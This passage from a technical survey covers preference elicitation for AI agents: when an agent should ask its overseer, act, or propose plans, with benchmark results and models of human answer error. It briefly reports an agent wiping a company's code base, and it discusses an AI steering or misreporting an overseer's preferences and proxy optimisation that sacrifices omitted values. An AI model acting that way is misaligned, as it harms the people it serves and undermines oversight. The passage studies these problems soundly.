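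In their tests on answering questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a shortcut for this part. They set the probability of a correction at 1 minus the largest weight, which is 0.5 in the example, instead of simulating whether each possible user would object. They then added the value of the corrected answer to the full average score of the first one. For the company, this would make acting worth 0.70 + 0.5 × (0.79 − 0.05) = 1.07, although no plan scores more than 0.9 under any hypothesis. The shortcut works if a rejected answer is worth almost nothing, as they assume. But B would still be worth 0.6 to an overseer in a hurry, so the shortcut counts some of its value twice and makes the AI too likely to act.

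A correction can also come too late. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a 2025 news report that an AI agent made by the software company Replit wiped a company's code base during a test run. An agent can reduce this danger by showing its plan and waiting for approval before acting. But if the overseer approves one plan, the agent learns little about whether they would prefer another. An overseer in a hurry might approve plan B because it is acceptable, without learning that plan A exists. Showing both plans would reveal which one the overseer prefers.

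### Tests on household tasks

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a benchmark that Patel and colleagues published in 2025. An agent has to complete long cooking tasks, such as making an omelette for breakfast, in a text-based simulation of a home with more than 230 objects. The simulated user has hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the share of these preferences that the agent has satisfied by the end.

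REVOIR satisfied 58.8 percent of the preferences for previously seen user profiles and 56.0 percent for new ones. A model that Patel and colleagues had trained to ask useful questions satisfied 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions. Both methods used the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B.

The higher figures come from a version of REVOIR whose instructions included the seen profiles as examples. Without them, REVOIR satisfied 51.5 and 49.5 percent, about the same as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. It therefore kept much of its lead over the trained model, but the examples of other users clearly helped.

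The comparison was not perfectly even. REVOIR asked all its questions before it committed to a plan, while the other methods could ask as they went along, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider a disadvantage for REVOIR. On the other hand, Patel and colleagues had not designed their methods to weigh the benefit of a question against the burden of asking it. REVOIR did weigh them, but its threshold was very low, since a question was worth asking if it would raise the expected share of satisfied preferences by more than 0.05 percentage points. It therefore asked few questions mostly because it estimated that further answers would help little. Some of those estimates may have been wrong, since even REVOIR's best version left more than 40 percent of the preferences unsatisfied.

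### When the user can correct the answer

The researchers tested corrections on a different task, answering 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. One question was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which could refer to the 1947 film or a later version. Another language model played a user who had one meaning in mind. The user could correct the assistant's first answer in half of the tests but not in the other half.

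Messages cost nothing up to a set length, after which the cost rose with the number of extra words. With the most generous limits and a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, the average numbers per conversation were:

| Method | Questions if the answer is final | Questions if the user can correct it | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 |
| Same method, using information gain | 9.06 | 8.53 | 1.67 |
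| Ask until uncertainty falls below a threshold | 3.86 | 9.91 | 1.95 |
| ReAct (the model reasons in words, then asks or answers) | 3.80 | 4.45 | 0.64 |

REVOIR asked less than half as many questions when the user could correct it. Its total of questions and corrections fell from 5.57 to 3.85, and its answers were slightly more accurate. The other methods' totals all rose. With the strictest length limits, REVOIR's total also rose a little, from 1.94 to 2.24, because it was already asking few questions that corrections could replace.

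Increasing a model's reasoning effort did not have the same effect as calculating the value of a question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the model asked for very few clarifications, and its accuracy improved little and unevenly. They saw similar trends in other reasoning models, and suggest that the models spent the extra effort on writing a better answer rather than checking whether they had understood the question.

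A model can sometimes avoid asking a question by covering every possibility in its answer. With low reasoning effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the Santa question with a list of actors from several versions. With more than minimal reasoning, answering directly in this way was more accurate than all the interactive methods, partly because the scoring didn't penalise long answers. An AI can't carry out every possible plan, since a company can't move its records in four ways at once, but it can offer the overseer several plans to choose from.

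Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also checked how realistic the simulated user was. Nine people from their university read finished conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. Several of these 10 looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user had meant. Real users may therefore correct an assistant less often than the simulated one did, which would make acting first less valuable than the results suggest. The check covered only factual questions, and no real users took part in the household tests.

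### Asking about the difference between candidate plans

*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system for a robot that puts groceries in a fridge. The system writes its questions by comparing possible preferences and the plans they lead to. The robot first sees two demonstrations of how the user stores food, which several rules could explain. If the user put apples and pears on the top shelf, the rule might be "fruit goes on top" or "apples and pears go on top, and other fruit goes wherever there is space".

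A language model writes five rules that fit the demonstrations, then makes a plan for each. For each plan, APRICOT calculates how much worse it would be than the best of the five under each rule, then averages these losses. This is the expected loss that Chajewska and colleagues used to decide when to stop asking questions, but limited to five plans and five rules. If any plan's expected loss is 0.07 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, APRICOT asks no more questions and follows that plan.

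Otherwise, the model writes two yes-or-no questions for each pair of rules, so five rules produce ten pairs and 20 questions. For each rule, the model plays a user who follows it and estimates how likely that user is to answer yes to each question. APRICOT then asks the question with the highest information gain, uses the answer to update the probabilities of the rules, and checks the expected loss again.

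Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 computer-generated cases, with a language model as the user:

| Method | Correct preferences |
|---|---|
| Infer the rule from demonstrations only | 35% |
| One model asks questions and decides when to stop | 39% |
| The model writes candidate rules first, then asks | 43% |
| APRICOT | 58% |

APRICOT asked an average of 2.15 questions, about 72 percent fewer than the second method in the table and 46 percent fewer than the third. A preference counted as correct if the plan it produced was also the best plan under the user's true preference. So the robot could misunderstand the user and still succeed, as long as the misunderstanding didn't change where it put the food.

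APRICOT uses the plans to decide when to stop asking questions, but not to choose which question to ask. It chooses questions by information gain, so it might ask the company's overseer about contractors first, even if only the trade-off between speed and reliability could decide between A and B.

APRICOT also assumes one of its five rules is equivalent to the true preference. If none is, the user's answers can make it confident in a wrong rule. In a separate test, a real robot worked through nine fridge scenarios. In the most crowded ones, it found a suitable place for 96 percent of the items, and 89 percent went where the preference allowed. This test used the preference APRICOT had inferred, so it measured how well the robot carried out that preference, not whether the preference was correct.

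### Recognising when no question is necessary

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, built a benchmark to test whether language models recognise when an unknown preference can't affect the choice. The correct response depends on which plans are acceptable:

- If one plan is acceptable under every preference that fits the request, the model should act.
- If every possible preference has an acceptable plan but no plan suits them all, the model should ask the question that decides between them.
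- If no plan meets the requirements, the model should propose the cheapest change to them that the rules permit.

The company's AI should therefore choose A if only A and D are available, but ask about R if the choice is between A and B. If the overseer wants the move finished by Monday and no plan is fast enough, the AI should propose a later deadline.

The benchmark covers allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching two groups according to their preferences. Its 4,320 tasks come in pairs that have the same kind of missing or uncertain information, but it prevents action in only one task of each pair. A model that never simply acted could get at most half of the tasks right, and would never get both tasks in a pair right. Programs that find exact solutions supplied the correct responses, so there were no real or simulated users.

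OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.57 percent of tasks and got both tasks right in 85.56 percent of pairs. Nearly all its errors were on tasks where it already had enough information to act. Anthropic's Claude-5-Sonnet showed the same pattern:

| Model | Errors when it should have acted | Errors when it should have asked or proposed a change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 303 of 2,160 (14.0%) | 18 of 2,160 (0.8%) |
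| Claude-5-Sonnet | 468 of 2,160 (21.7%) | 83 of 2,160 (3.8%) |

These models asked too many questions, unlike the reasoning models in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, which asked too few. The two studies used different models, tasks and instructions, and instructions alone can make a large difference. On 540 further pairs, Li, Lin and colleagues compared their original instructions with a version that spelled out exactly what each response had to contain. GPT-6 Astra's score on pairs rose from 76.67 to 98.33 percent with the more explicit version, although it had to make the same decisions. A developer whose agent asks too many questions may be able to fix this by changing the instructions.

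GPT-6 Astra correctly recognised all 720 tasks in which the requirements had to change, but none of its responses passed the full check, because they left out the resulting action or put it in the wrong place. The original instructions contributed to these failures because they didn't consistently specify where the action should go.

The benchmark's rule for asking doesn't account for how much is at stake. It would require a question even if R were known to lie between 0.95 and 1.05, in which case a wrong choice between A and B could lose at most 0.15 points.

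### Different models, different questions

When a language model judges which information is worth having, the choice of model affects what the overseer is asked. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) had 11 openly available models rate whether 142 short arguments provided information worth pursuing for 71 different purposes. For most pairs of models, the ratings had a correlation of 0.20 to 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

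One argument was that a multi-party system could make it harder to form a majority. All the models rated this argument worth pursuing in a discussion of multi-party systems. When the topic was opposing collectivism, three models scored the same argument at least 0.97 out of 1, while all three Qwen models scored it at or near zero.

De Lima and Yang chose to study conversations that don't end in a decision, such as oral history interviews. REVOIR has a clearer standard for valuing a question, which is its effect on the plan, but the model still supplies the hypotheses, simulated answers and scores. Two models following the same procedure could therefore choose different questions.

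Training can also push a model towards asking about everything. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a complete description of a user's taste in films and remove one piece of information at a time. One model writes a question that would recover each missing piece. They then train another model to ask these questions in reverse order, from general topics such as genre to details such as favourite directors.

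This teaches the model to reconstruct the user's whole profile. A whole profile is useful for a service that will recommend hundreds of films, but building one takes more questions than a single choice requires.

### Studies with real people

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested model-written questions on 388 people. In their method, *generative active task elicitation* (GATE), GPT-4 asked participants questions for up to five minutes. Another group wrote down their preferences without help. The study covered which articles people wanted to read, when they thought it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what they thought a valid email address could look like.

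Afterwards, participants judged new cases, such as 16 articles or 28 situations involving stolen bread. GPT-4 used what each person had said to estimate the probability that they would answer yes to each case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers also measured how quickly the score improved during the five minutes.

GPT-4 asked participants to judge examples, answer yes-or-no questions, or answer open-ended questions such as "What hobbies do you enjoy, and why?" For articles and email addresses, open-ended questions worked better than participants' own written descriptions by the measure that rewarded speed, and about as well for the moral question. Participants generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to judge examples or say yes or no.

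By the end of the five minutes, the advantage was not always statistically significant. The model seemed to learn the most useful things early and gain little from further questions. Its instructions were to explore a wide range of interests and not to assume that any answer was complete, so it had no way to tell when it knew enough for a particular decision. An early version that let people chat freely with the model did worse because the model repeated itself or lost track of the task.

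Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, turn a user's answers into written rules. Their system, CLIPR, first uses examples of the choices it will face to identify how the options differ, such as whether a drink is hot or cold. It asks the user only about differences the conversation hasn't covered. It then writes rules such as "Always serve drinks cold" and uses them to choose from a fixed list of options.

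If CLIPR's accuracy drops unexpectedly, it can ask another question and revise the rules. It keeps a revision only if the new rules do at least as well on the decisions the user has already judged. In one test, a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, and CLIPR accepted only 8 of the 33 resulting revisions.

Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with GATE in simulations and in a study with 30 people:

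| Test | Who answered | CLIPR | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous kitchen requests | Simulated user | 83.3% | 64.0% |
| Tidying a house | Simulated user | 47.8% | 33.8% |
| Fetching objects | Simulated user | 67.1% | 60.3% |
| Kitchen choices like those in the examples | Real people | 84.0% | 69.5% |
| Choices in new situations | Real people | 87.3% | 85.3% |

With real people, CLIPR was clearly better on familiar choices, but its small lead in new situations was not statistically significant. Participants found it less effort than a method that learned from continual corrections, and 96.7 percent agreed that its rules accurately represented their preferences. The study used a fixed preference profile for all three methods, so it did not test how CLIPR handles people who change their minds.

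An overseer can read these rules before the AI acts on them. For the company, "Never give contractors access to customer files" would be easy to check and correct. A rule such as "Put reliability before speed" is less helpful. Taken literally, it favours B over A even if the overseer has an R of 0.6 and would prefer A's 3 extra points of speed to B's 3 extra points of reliability.

The people in these two studies answered questions about articles, stolen bread, email addresses and kitchen choices. None of them had to compare long plans, which is what the company's overseer does. A model that can predict which article someone will read may still misjudge which plan they would choose.

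Chat logs give some idea of how often people object without being asked. A 2024 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, cited by Li, Tamkin and colleagues, found explicit feedback in as many as 30 percent of chats with AI systems. The most common kind, at about 35 percent of cases, was a user rephrasing their last message, presumably because the system had misunderstood it. Rephrasing in a chat takes one more message, but an overseer who rephrases a request after the AI has started moving records may have more to undo.

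## How reliable the overseer's answers are

In most experiments so far, a computer answered the questions, usually correctly. A human overseer may misread a question, get tired or have no settled opinion. To allow for this, the AI needs a response model that describes how often and when people give wrong answers.

### The standard response model

Researchers usually assume that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. If the overseer compares plans x and y, the standard model is

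Pr(overseer prefers x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × [V(x) − V(y)]))

This is a *logistic function*, an S-shaped curve. The probability is 1/2 when the plans are equally good, and it approaches 1 as x's lead grows. The sharpness, β, controls how quickly it rises. The overseer answers at random if β is zero and almost always picks the better plan if β is very large. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses a version for any number of options with β set to 1, and notes that a program can also learn β from the person's answers.

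With a sharpness of 1, the model predicts these mistakes when the overseer compares A with B:

| True value of R | B's lead over A | Chance of a wrong answer | Average loss from following the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 43% | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 18% | 0.27 |
| 1.9 | 2.7 | 6% | 0.17 |

The overseer is most likely to be wrong when a mistake costs least, so the average loss is never more than about 0.28 points.

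The meaning of a sharpness of 1 depends on the unit, because doubling all the weights at the same sharpness would double every lead and make the model predict fewer mistakes. In the example, the unit is still one point of speed.

### What mistakes do to the value of a question

If the overseer always answers truthfully, "Is R at least 1?" is worth 0.25 points. Suppose instead that the answer is wrong with probability e, whatever R is. The question is then worth

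0.25 − 1.25e

or nothing, if this is negative. At an error rate of 10 percent it is worth 0.125 points, and at 20 percent it is worth nothing.

The value falls this quickly because only a "no" changes the decision. Without an answer the company would choose B, and after a "no" it switches to A. Switching gains 0.75 points on average if R is below 1 and loses 1.5 if R is above 1. At an error rate of 20 percent, a third of all "no" answers are mistaken, so the losses cancel out the gains. At 25 percent, an AI that took every answer as true would do about 0.06 points worse on average than if it hadn't asked.

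Accuracy matters even more when the overseer's effort is counted. If answering takes 0.2 points of effort, this question is not worth asking when the error rate is above 4 percent.

Mistakes that follow the logistic model do less damage. With a sharpness of 1, the overseer would choose the wrong plan about 25 percent of the time when comparing A with B, averaged over the possible values of R. The comparison is still worth about 0.04 points, because most of the mistakes happen when the plans are nearly equal. With a sharpness of 3, the comparison is worth 0.21 points.

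### When one wrong answer rules out the truth

Methods that keep a feasible set often treat each answer as a hard constraint, which is risky if the answer might be wrong. Suppose R is really 1.9 and the overseer mistakenly says it is less than 1. The AI removes every value from 1 to 2, including the true one. A becomes necessarily optimal with a maximum regret of zero, although the company would lose 2.7 points by choosing it. The AI then has no reason to ask another question, so the mistake may never be discovered.

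With Bayesian updating, the AI can recover from a wrong answer. If it assumes that 10 percent of the overseer's answers are wrong, a "no" raises the probability that R is below 1 from 33 to 82 percent, not to 100, so later answers can still correct a mistake.

Worst-case methods can also allow for errors. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) describes a method that marks each answer 0 for right or 1 for wrong. The program reverses the inequality for any answer marked wrong, and it can mark no more than a set share of the answers as wrong.

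Suppose the overseer says in three separate answers that R is less than 1, at least 0.75 and at least 1.5. The first and third answers contradict each other, so the ordinary feasible set is empty. If one of the three may be wrong, R is either between 0.75 and 1 or between 1.5 and 2. The minimax regret rule can still choose B, which could lose at most 0.75 points, while A could lose up to 3.

*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) instead allows inconsistent answers only when the options are close in value. If the overseer prefers A to B and the AI allows for a misjudgement of up to 0.6 points, R could be as high as 1.2, which raises A's maximum regret from zero to 0.6. This approach usually leaves a smaller feasible set than allowing any answer to be wrong, but it doesn't protect the company from an overseer who clicks the wrong button when the difference is large.

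The company can also ask the same question twice. At an error rate of 20 percent, a single answer to "Is R at least 1?" is worth nothing, but two independent answers are together worth 0.12 points, because the company can then choose to switch to A only if both are "no". However, an overseer who remembers the first answer may repeat it.

A person who gives different answers to the same question may have made an error, or their preferences may depend on the situation. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) distinguishes the two. For example, an overseer might care more about speed the day after the old system crashes. Averaging the answers would help with random errors, but here it would mix two real preferences.

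Even a correct answer can lead the AI to rule out the overseer's true preferences if the AI misinterprets it. Suppose the overseer would give up 2 points to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing all the records. If the AI assumes that people weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities, it concludes that losing the records would cost at least 200 points. But people may give too much weight to small probabilities. If this overseer treats 1 percent like 5 percent, the loss could be as small as 40 points, and the AI would wrongly exclude a true value of 60 from its feasible set. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) gives a formal example in which a program assumes a standard theory of choice, but the person follows cumulative prospect theory, which allows for distorted probabilities.

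Errors don't always do this much damage. *Form + Function* (2019) simulated customers who gave reversed answers about a product's shape. When 20 percent of the answers were reversed, the share of shape preferences the program predicted correctly fell from 65.1 to 58.6 percent. Its accuracy for overall preferences, which also depended on other information, fell only from 88.7 to 87.8 percent.

### Questions that are easier to answer

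Bıyık and his colleagues give an example of a question that looks efficient but is almost impossible to answer. A robot has to learn how fast its user wants it to move, which could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. If it asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, either answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but few people could tell the two movements apart.

The robot chose this question by *volume removal*, which tries to eliminate as many reward functions as possible. Bıyık and colleagues proved that under this rule, showing the person two identical movements counts as an ideal question. They used information gain instead, with a response model that allows for mistakes:

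information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the reward were known

The first term measures how hard it is for the robot to predict the answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be even with fixed preferences. The earlier formula for information gain left out the second term because it assumed people always answer correctly. When two movements are almost identical, both terms are close to 1 bit, so the robot learns almost nothing from the answer.

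Fifteen people tested both methods in simulations, and 12 tested them with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier. In the two simulations where the researchers checked, participants also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

In simulations, an "About Equal" option also reduced the number of wrong answers. The response model for this option has a parameter for the smallest difference a person notices. If this parameter is set to 1 in the records example, the chance that the overseer wrongly picks A when R is 1.1 falls from 43 to 21 percent. The chance that they answer "About Equal" is 45 percent. Such an answer suggests that either plan would do.

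### Whole plans or single trade-offs

The overseer could compare A with B as complete plans or answer a trade-off question, such as "Would you give up one point of speed for one point of reliability?" Both answers depend on whether R is above 1, but their error rates may differ. If R is 1.9, B is better than A by 2.7 points, while the trade-off is worth 0.9. With a sharpness of 1, the overseer would be wrong 6 percent of the time about the plans and 29 percent of the time about the trade-off.

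Comparing complete plans takes more reading, though, and the overseer may lose track of some details. If this reduces the sharpness to less than a third, the trade-off question is more reliable. The AI could also ask about a larger trade-off, with three points of each feature. That question has the same difference in value as A and B and leaves out the rest of the plans, but the overseer still has to imagine what three points of reliability would mean in practice.

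Whole plans also show what each step leads to, which short clips may leave out. Suppose one clip shows staff moving half the records directly and another shows them finishing a test copy. The first makes more immediate progress, but the second may be the better way to start. An overseer who prefers the second could be judging either the result so far or the decision behind it.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this ambiguity with a delivery game. A vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and earned 50 for reaching its destination. People compared short paths. Many learning programs assume that people prefer the path with the higher total reward, but people may instead prefer the path with the better decisions, measured by its regret. The researchers tried to bring people's answers closer to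 one assumption or the other:

| What they changed | Target | Answers significantly closer to the target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each path's score on the target measure | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Showed each path's score on the target measure | Decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in the same game | Total reward | Yes | No |
| Trained people in the same game | Decisions | Yes | Yes |
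| Trained people, then tested them in another game | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then tested them in another game | Decisions | No | Yes |
| Changed the question | Total reward | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Changed the question | Decisions | No | Yes |

Showing the scores isn't practical for the company because it requires knowing the true reward function, but changing the question is easy. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". But wording can have unexpected effects. In a version of the game that involved chance, the researchers asked which path people would prefer to start with, hoping they would judge where each path was likely to lead. Instead, people shifted significantly towards judging the decisions.

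Training people to judge decisions didn't carry over to the second game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning both the calculation and a new game tired people. People's answers in that game also fitted the decision-based model fairly well even without training, which left less room for improvement.

The training and wording experiments had only 9 or 10 people per group. The researchers taught everyone the true reward function before asking for preferences. The results therefore show that an interface can change how people apply values they have just learned, but not that it can help overseers work out their own values.

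### Telling the overseer what to focus on

People may also answer badly because they can't pay attention to every feature at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a robot that has already learned from a person's demonstrations. For example, someone teaching it to carry coffee may consistently keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people.

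An earlier method identifies the features that the robot learned poorly from the demonstrations. The robot discards what it learned about those features, keeps what it learned about the others, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. With this *informed prior*, it asks about the features it still needs to learn. It can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on that.

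In simulations, the informed prior led to behaviour that scored 13.0 percent higher than the standard method after 5 questions and 11.3 percent higher after 10, averaged over 20 settings. The largest improvement was 30.8 percent, after 4 questions in one setting.

Twelve people then compared simulated movements of a robot arm carrying a mug. Both the informed prior and the explanations significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. With explanations, people found the questions easier and reported less workload. But they didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they had no clear favourite among the four versions. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features, which it would normally have to infer.

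Directing the overseer's attention to one feature can also hide how they weigh it against others. If the AI told the company's overseer to think only about reliability, they would always choose B, which scores 7 to A's 4, and the AI would not learn whether those 3 points are worth 3 points of speed. Merker and colleagues saw a similar problem in their simulations, where explanations helped at first, but when only one feature had been poorly taught, performance later declined because the answers no longer showed how to balance it against the others. Some participants also disliked focusing on one feature. The AI would do better to ask the overseer to consider speed and reliability together.

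### Preferences formed during the questioning

The standard response model assumes that the overseer has fixed preferences and sometimes misreports them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review decades of research suggesting that people often form a preference only when asked for one. They may choose one of two options but rate the other higher. They react differently to a 90 percent survival rate than to a 10 percent mortality rate, and the order of the options can also affect their choice.

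The wording of a question could easily decide the overseer's choice about the records. Suppose the overseer's answers imply that R is 0.8 when the AI talks about records that survive, and 1.3 when it talks about records that are lost. The first wording favours A and the second favours B. Repeating either question might not reveal this, because the overseer might give the same answer every time.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies in two sets of ratings collected for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. In one dataset, a person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in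 16.7 percent of pairs.

They also report that 35.66 percent of the pairs of ratings in the second dataset were inconsistent, meaning the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. That figure is less convincing because it includes pairs in which one request really was more harmful than the other, so some difference was reasonable.

People who gave more consistent ratings also rated the requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. It is still unknown whether removing them would produce a better model.

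Random errors tend to cancel out as the number of answers grows, but errors caused by wording can all point in the same direction. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that systematic errors in training data did far more damage than the same proportion of random ones. It also describes *choice blindness*, in which people don't notice that someone has swapped the option they chose for another. In earlier experiments, such swaps influenced people's later choices and how they intended to vote. An AI that misreports an overseer's earlier answer could therefore change the overseer's later preferences.

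### Checking answers and helping people reflect

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that an AI check an overseer's answers by repeating a question later, changing the wording, reversing the order of the options or asking about the same value in another context. The AI can limit these checks to the answers that determine which plan is chosen, so the overseer doesn't need to repeat the whole interview.

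If the answers still disagree, the AI can treat them as a range. With R between 0.8 and 1.3, choosing A could lose up to 0.9 points and choosing B up to 0.6, so B is the better choice under minimax regret. The company can then decide whether a possible loss of 0.6 points justifies more discussion.

One objection is that an ordinary response model can already handle changing answers, since someone who chooses A in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when people weigh real considerations differently each time, but they argue that a program should not learn from variation caused by wording, or from answers given by people who have no opinion.

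Consistency checks also miss some misunderstandings. The overseer may always take "reliability" to mean that the website stays online, while the AI uses it to mean the share of records that survive. The overseer's answers would then be consistent but about the wrong thing. Asking the overseer to explain an answer could reveal the misunderstanding.

Explaining an answer can also help people decide what they think. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system in which people see examples of an agent's behaviour and say what they think of them. A language model then suggests features that may have influenced their judgements, and others they might consider. People explain whether each feature matters and can change their minds. The next question is about the example the system can judge with the least certainty.

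Twenty-one people used the system to define respectful behaviour in a simulated orchard, and nine used it for moral dilemmas involving a self-driving car. The system predicted their judgements 9 to 12 percent more accurately than a version without the reflective dialogue.

People made the judgements used in this test after talking to the system, so the dialogue may have shaped their preferences as well as revealed them. An overseer may want reflection to change their preferences, but the dialogue also gives an AI influence over the result. If the AI suggests thinking about lost records but not about delays, the overseer may end up with a higher R than they would have alone.

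### The work of checking a proposal

So far, the response models have assumed that the overseer can judge every option at no cost. In practice, someone may reject a good plan because checking it would take too long. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, include this in their model:

Pr(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−κ × [value gain − ρ × g(d)]))

The value gain is how much better the proposal is than the current plan. The distance d measures how much the proposal would change that plan, and g converts d into a checking burden. ρ measures how strongly the burden discourages this person, and κ is the sharpness.

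Suppose the company has provisionally adopted B, R is 0.6, and the AI proposes A. A is better by 1.2 points, so with a sharpness of 1 the standard model predicts a 77 percent chance that the overseer accepts it. If the effort of checking A is as bad for the overseer as losing 2 points, the chance falls to 31 percent. An AI that ignored this effort would treat a rejection as evidence that R is above 1.

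To learn the cost, the AI can vary the size of its proposals. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a user for whom κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5. A proposal's value gain equals its distance, while g is the distance squared. For four proposals, their formulas give:

| Distance | Value gain | Cost of checking | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
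| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |

The last column is the *Fisher information*, which measures how much the person's response would help to estimate ρ. Small changes reveal little because the person can check them easily whatever ρ is, as do very large ones because the person will almost certainly reject them. The most informative proposal has a distance of about 3, where the chance of acceptance is only 18 percent.

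Zhu and colleagues prove that the most informative proposal about ρ, the parameter for the burden of checking, always has less than a 50% chance of acceptance. The proof assumes that the checking burden eventually grows faster than the value gain, along with a few technical conditions. The result applies only to learning about ρ, and a different proposal may be better for learning what the person values.

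Their planner, PROSE-PLAN, looks two proposals ahead and takes into account what it would learn from the first response. They tested it on two simulated tasks. In one, the assistant had five proposals to guide a user along a shared path and then down the right one of four branches. In the other, it had two proposals and could use the first to find out which of two goals the user preferred. The shares of runs that reached the user's preferred goal were:

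| Method | Four branches, with costly checking | Two goals |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one proposal ahead | 21.5% | 55.0% |
| Looks two ahead but ignores what it would learn | – | 55.5% |
| PROSE-PLAN | 51.5% | 81.5% |
| Already knows the user's preferences and costs | 99.0% | 99.5% |

In the two-goal task, looking further ahead helped only when the planner anticipated what it would learn from the first response. In the four-branch task, PROSE-PLAN had no advantage when checking took little effort or when the shared path provided most of the value.

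The simulated users followed exactly the response model that the planner assumed, so these tests don't show how well the planner would work with people. Distance also may not predict well how hard a proposal is to check. For example, adding one outside contractor to plan B changes a single step, but the overseer might need a lawyer to review the contract before agreeing.

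## Missing considerations and consequences the overseer cannot see

A plan can be necessarily optimal on the listed features and still be the wrong choice, even if every answer the overseer gave was true. Suppose the overseer also cares whether the company could return to the old system if the new one failed. Plan A keeps the old system running for a month, so it scores 10 for *reversibility*. Plan B converts the records in place and scores 0. The overseer would value a point of reversibility at half a point of speed, but reversibility isn't one of the listed features.

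The true value of R is 1.5. The AI asks whether R is at least 1, the overseer truthfully answers yes, and B becomes necessarily optimal with a maximum regret of zero. Adding reversibility reverses the result:

| Plan | Value of the listed features | Value of reversibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 + 6P | 5 | 19 + 6P |
| B | 15.5 + 6P | 0 | 15.5 + 6P |

A is better by 3.5 points. Its full lead over B is 8 − 3R, which is at least 2 for any R the overseer considers possible, so no answer to the question about R could have changed which was better. The worst-case limit on the loss doesn't apply because the true reward function isn't in the feasible set.

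More questions about R and P wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the overseer's answers would all be consistent. Asking the overseer to compare whole plans might reveal it. An overseer who knows that A can be undone would choose A over B, which implies that R is below 1 and contradicts the earlier answer. But an AI that expects occasional wrong answers may attribute the contradiction to one, even though it is the only sign that a feature is missing.

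### When a better score means a worse outcome

A missing feature does the most harm when it competes with the listed ones for the same resources. For example, the company's staff have to divide their time between keeping the old system ready and checking the copied records. If the AI gets credit only for reliability, it will move all the hours spent on the old system to checking.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation. A person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The AI's reward, the *proxy*, includes only some of them. Raising any attribute uses limited resources. If the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the AI could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

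This may be harmless if the lowest level is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove when it is certain to be harmful, meaning that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any level one cares to name. Roughly, two conditions must hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition typically holds when attributes have diminishing returns. They measure this by an attribute's *sensitivity*:

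sensitivity = extra utility from a small increase ÷ extra resources the increase uses

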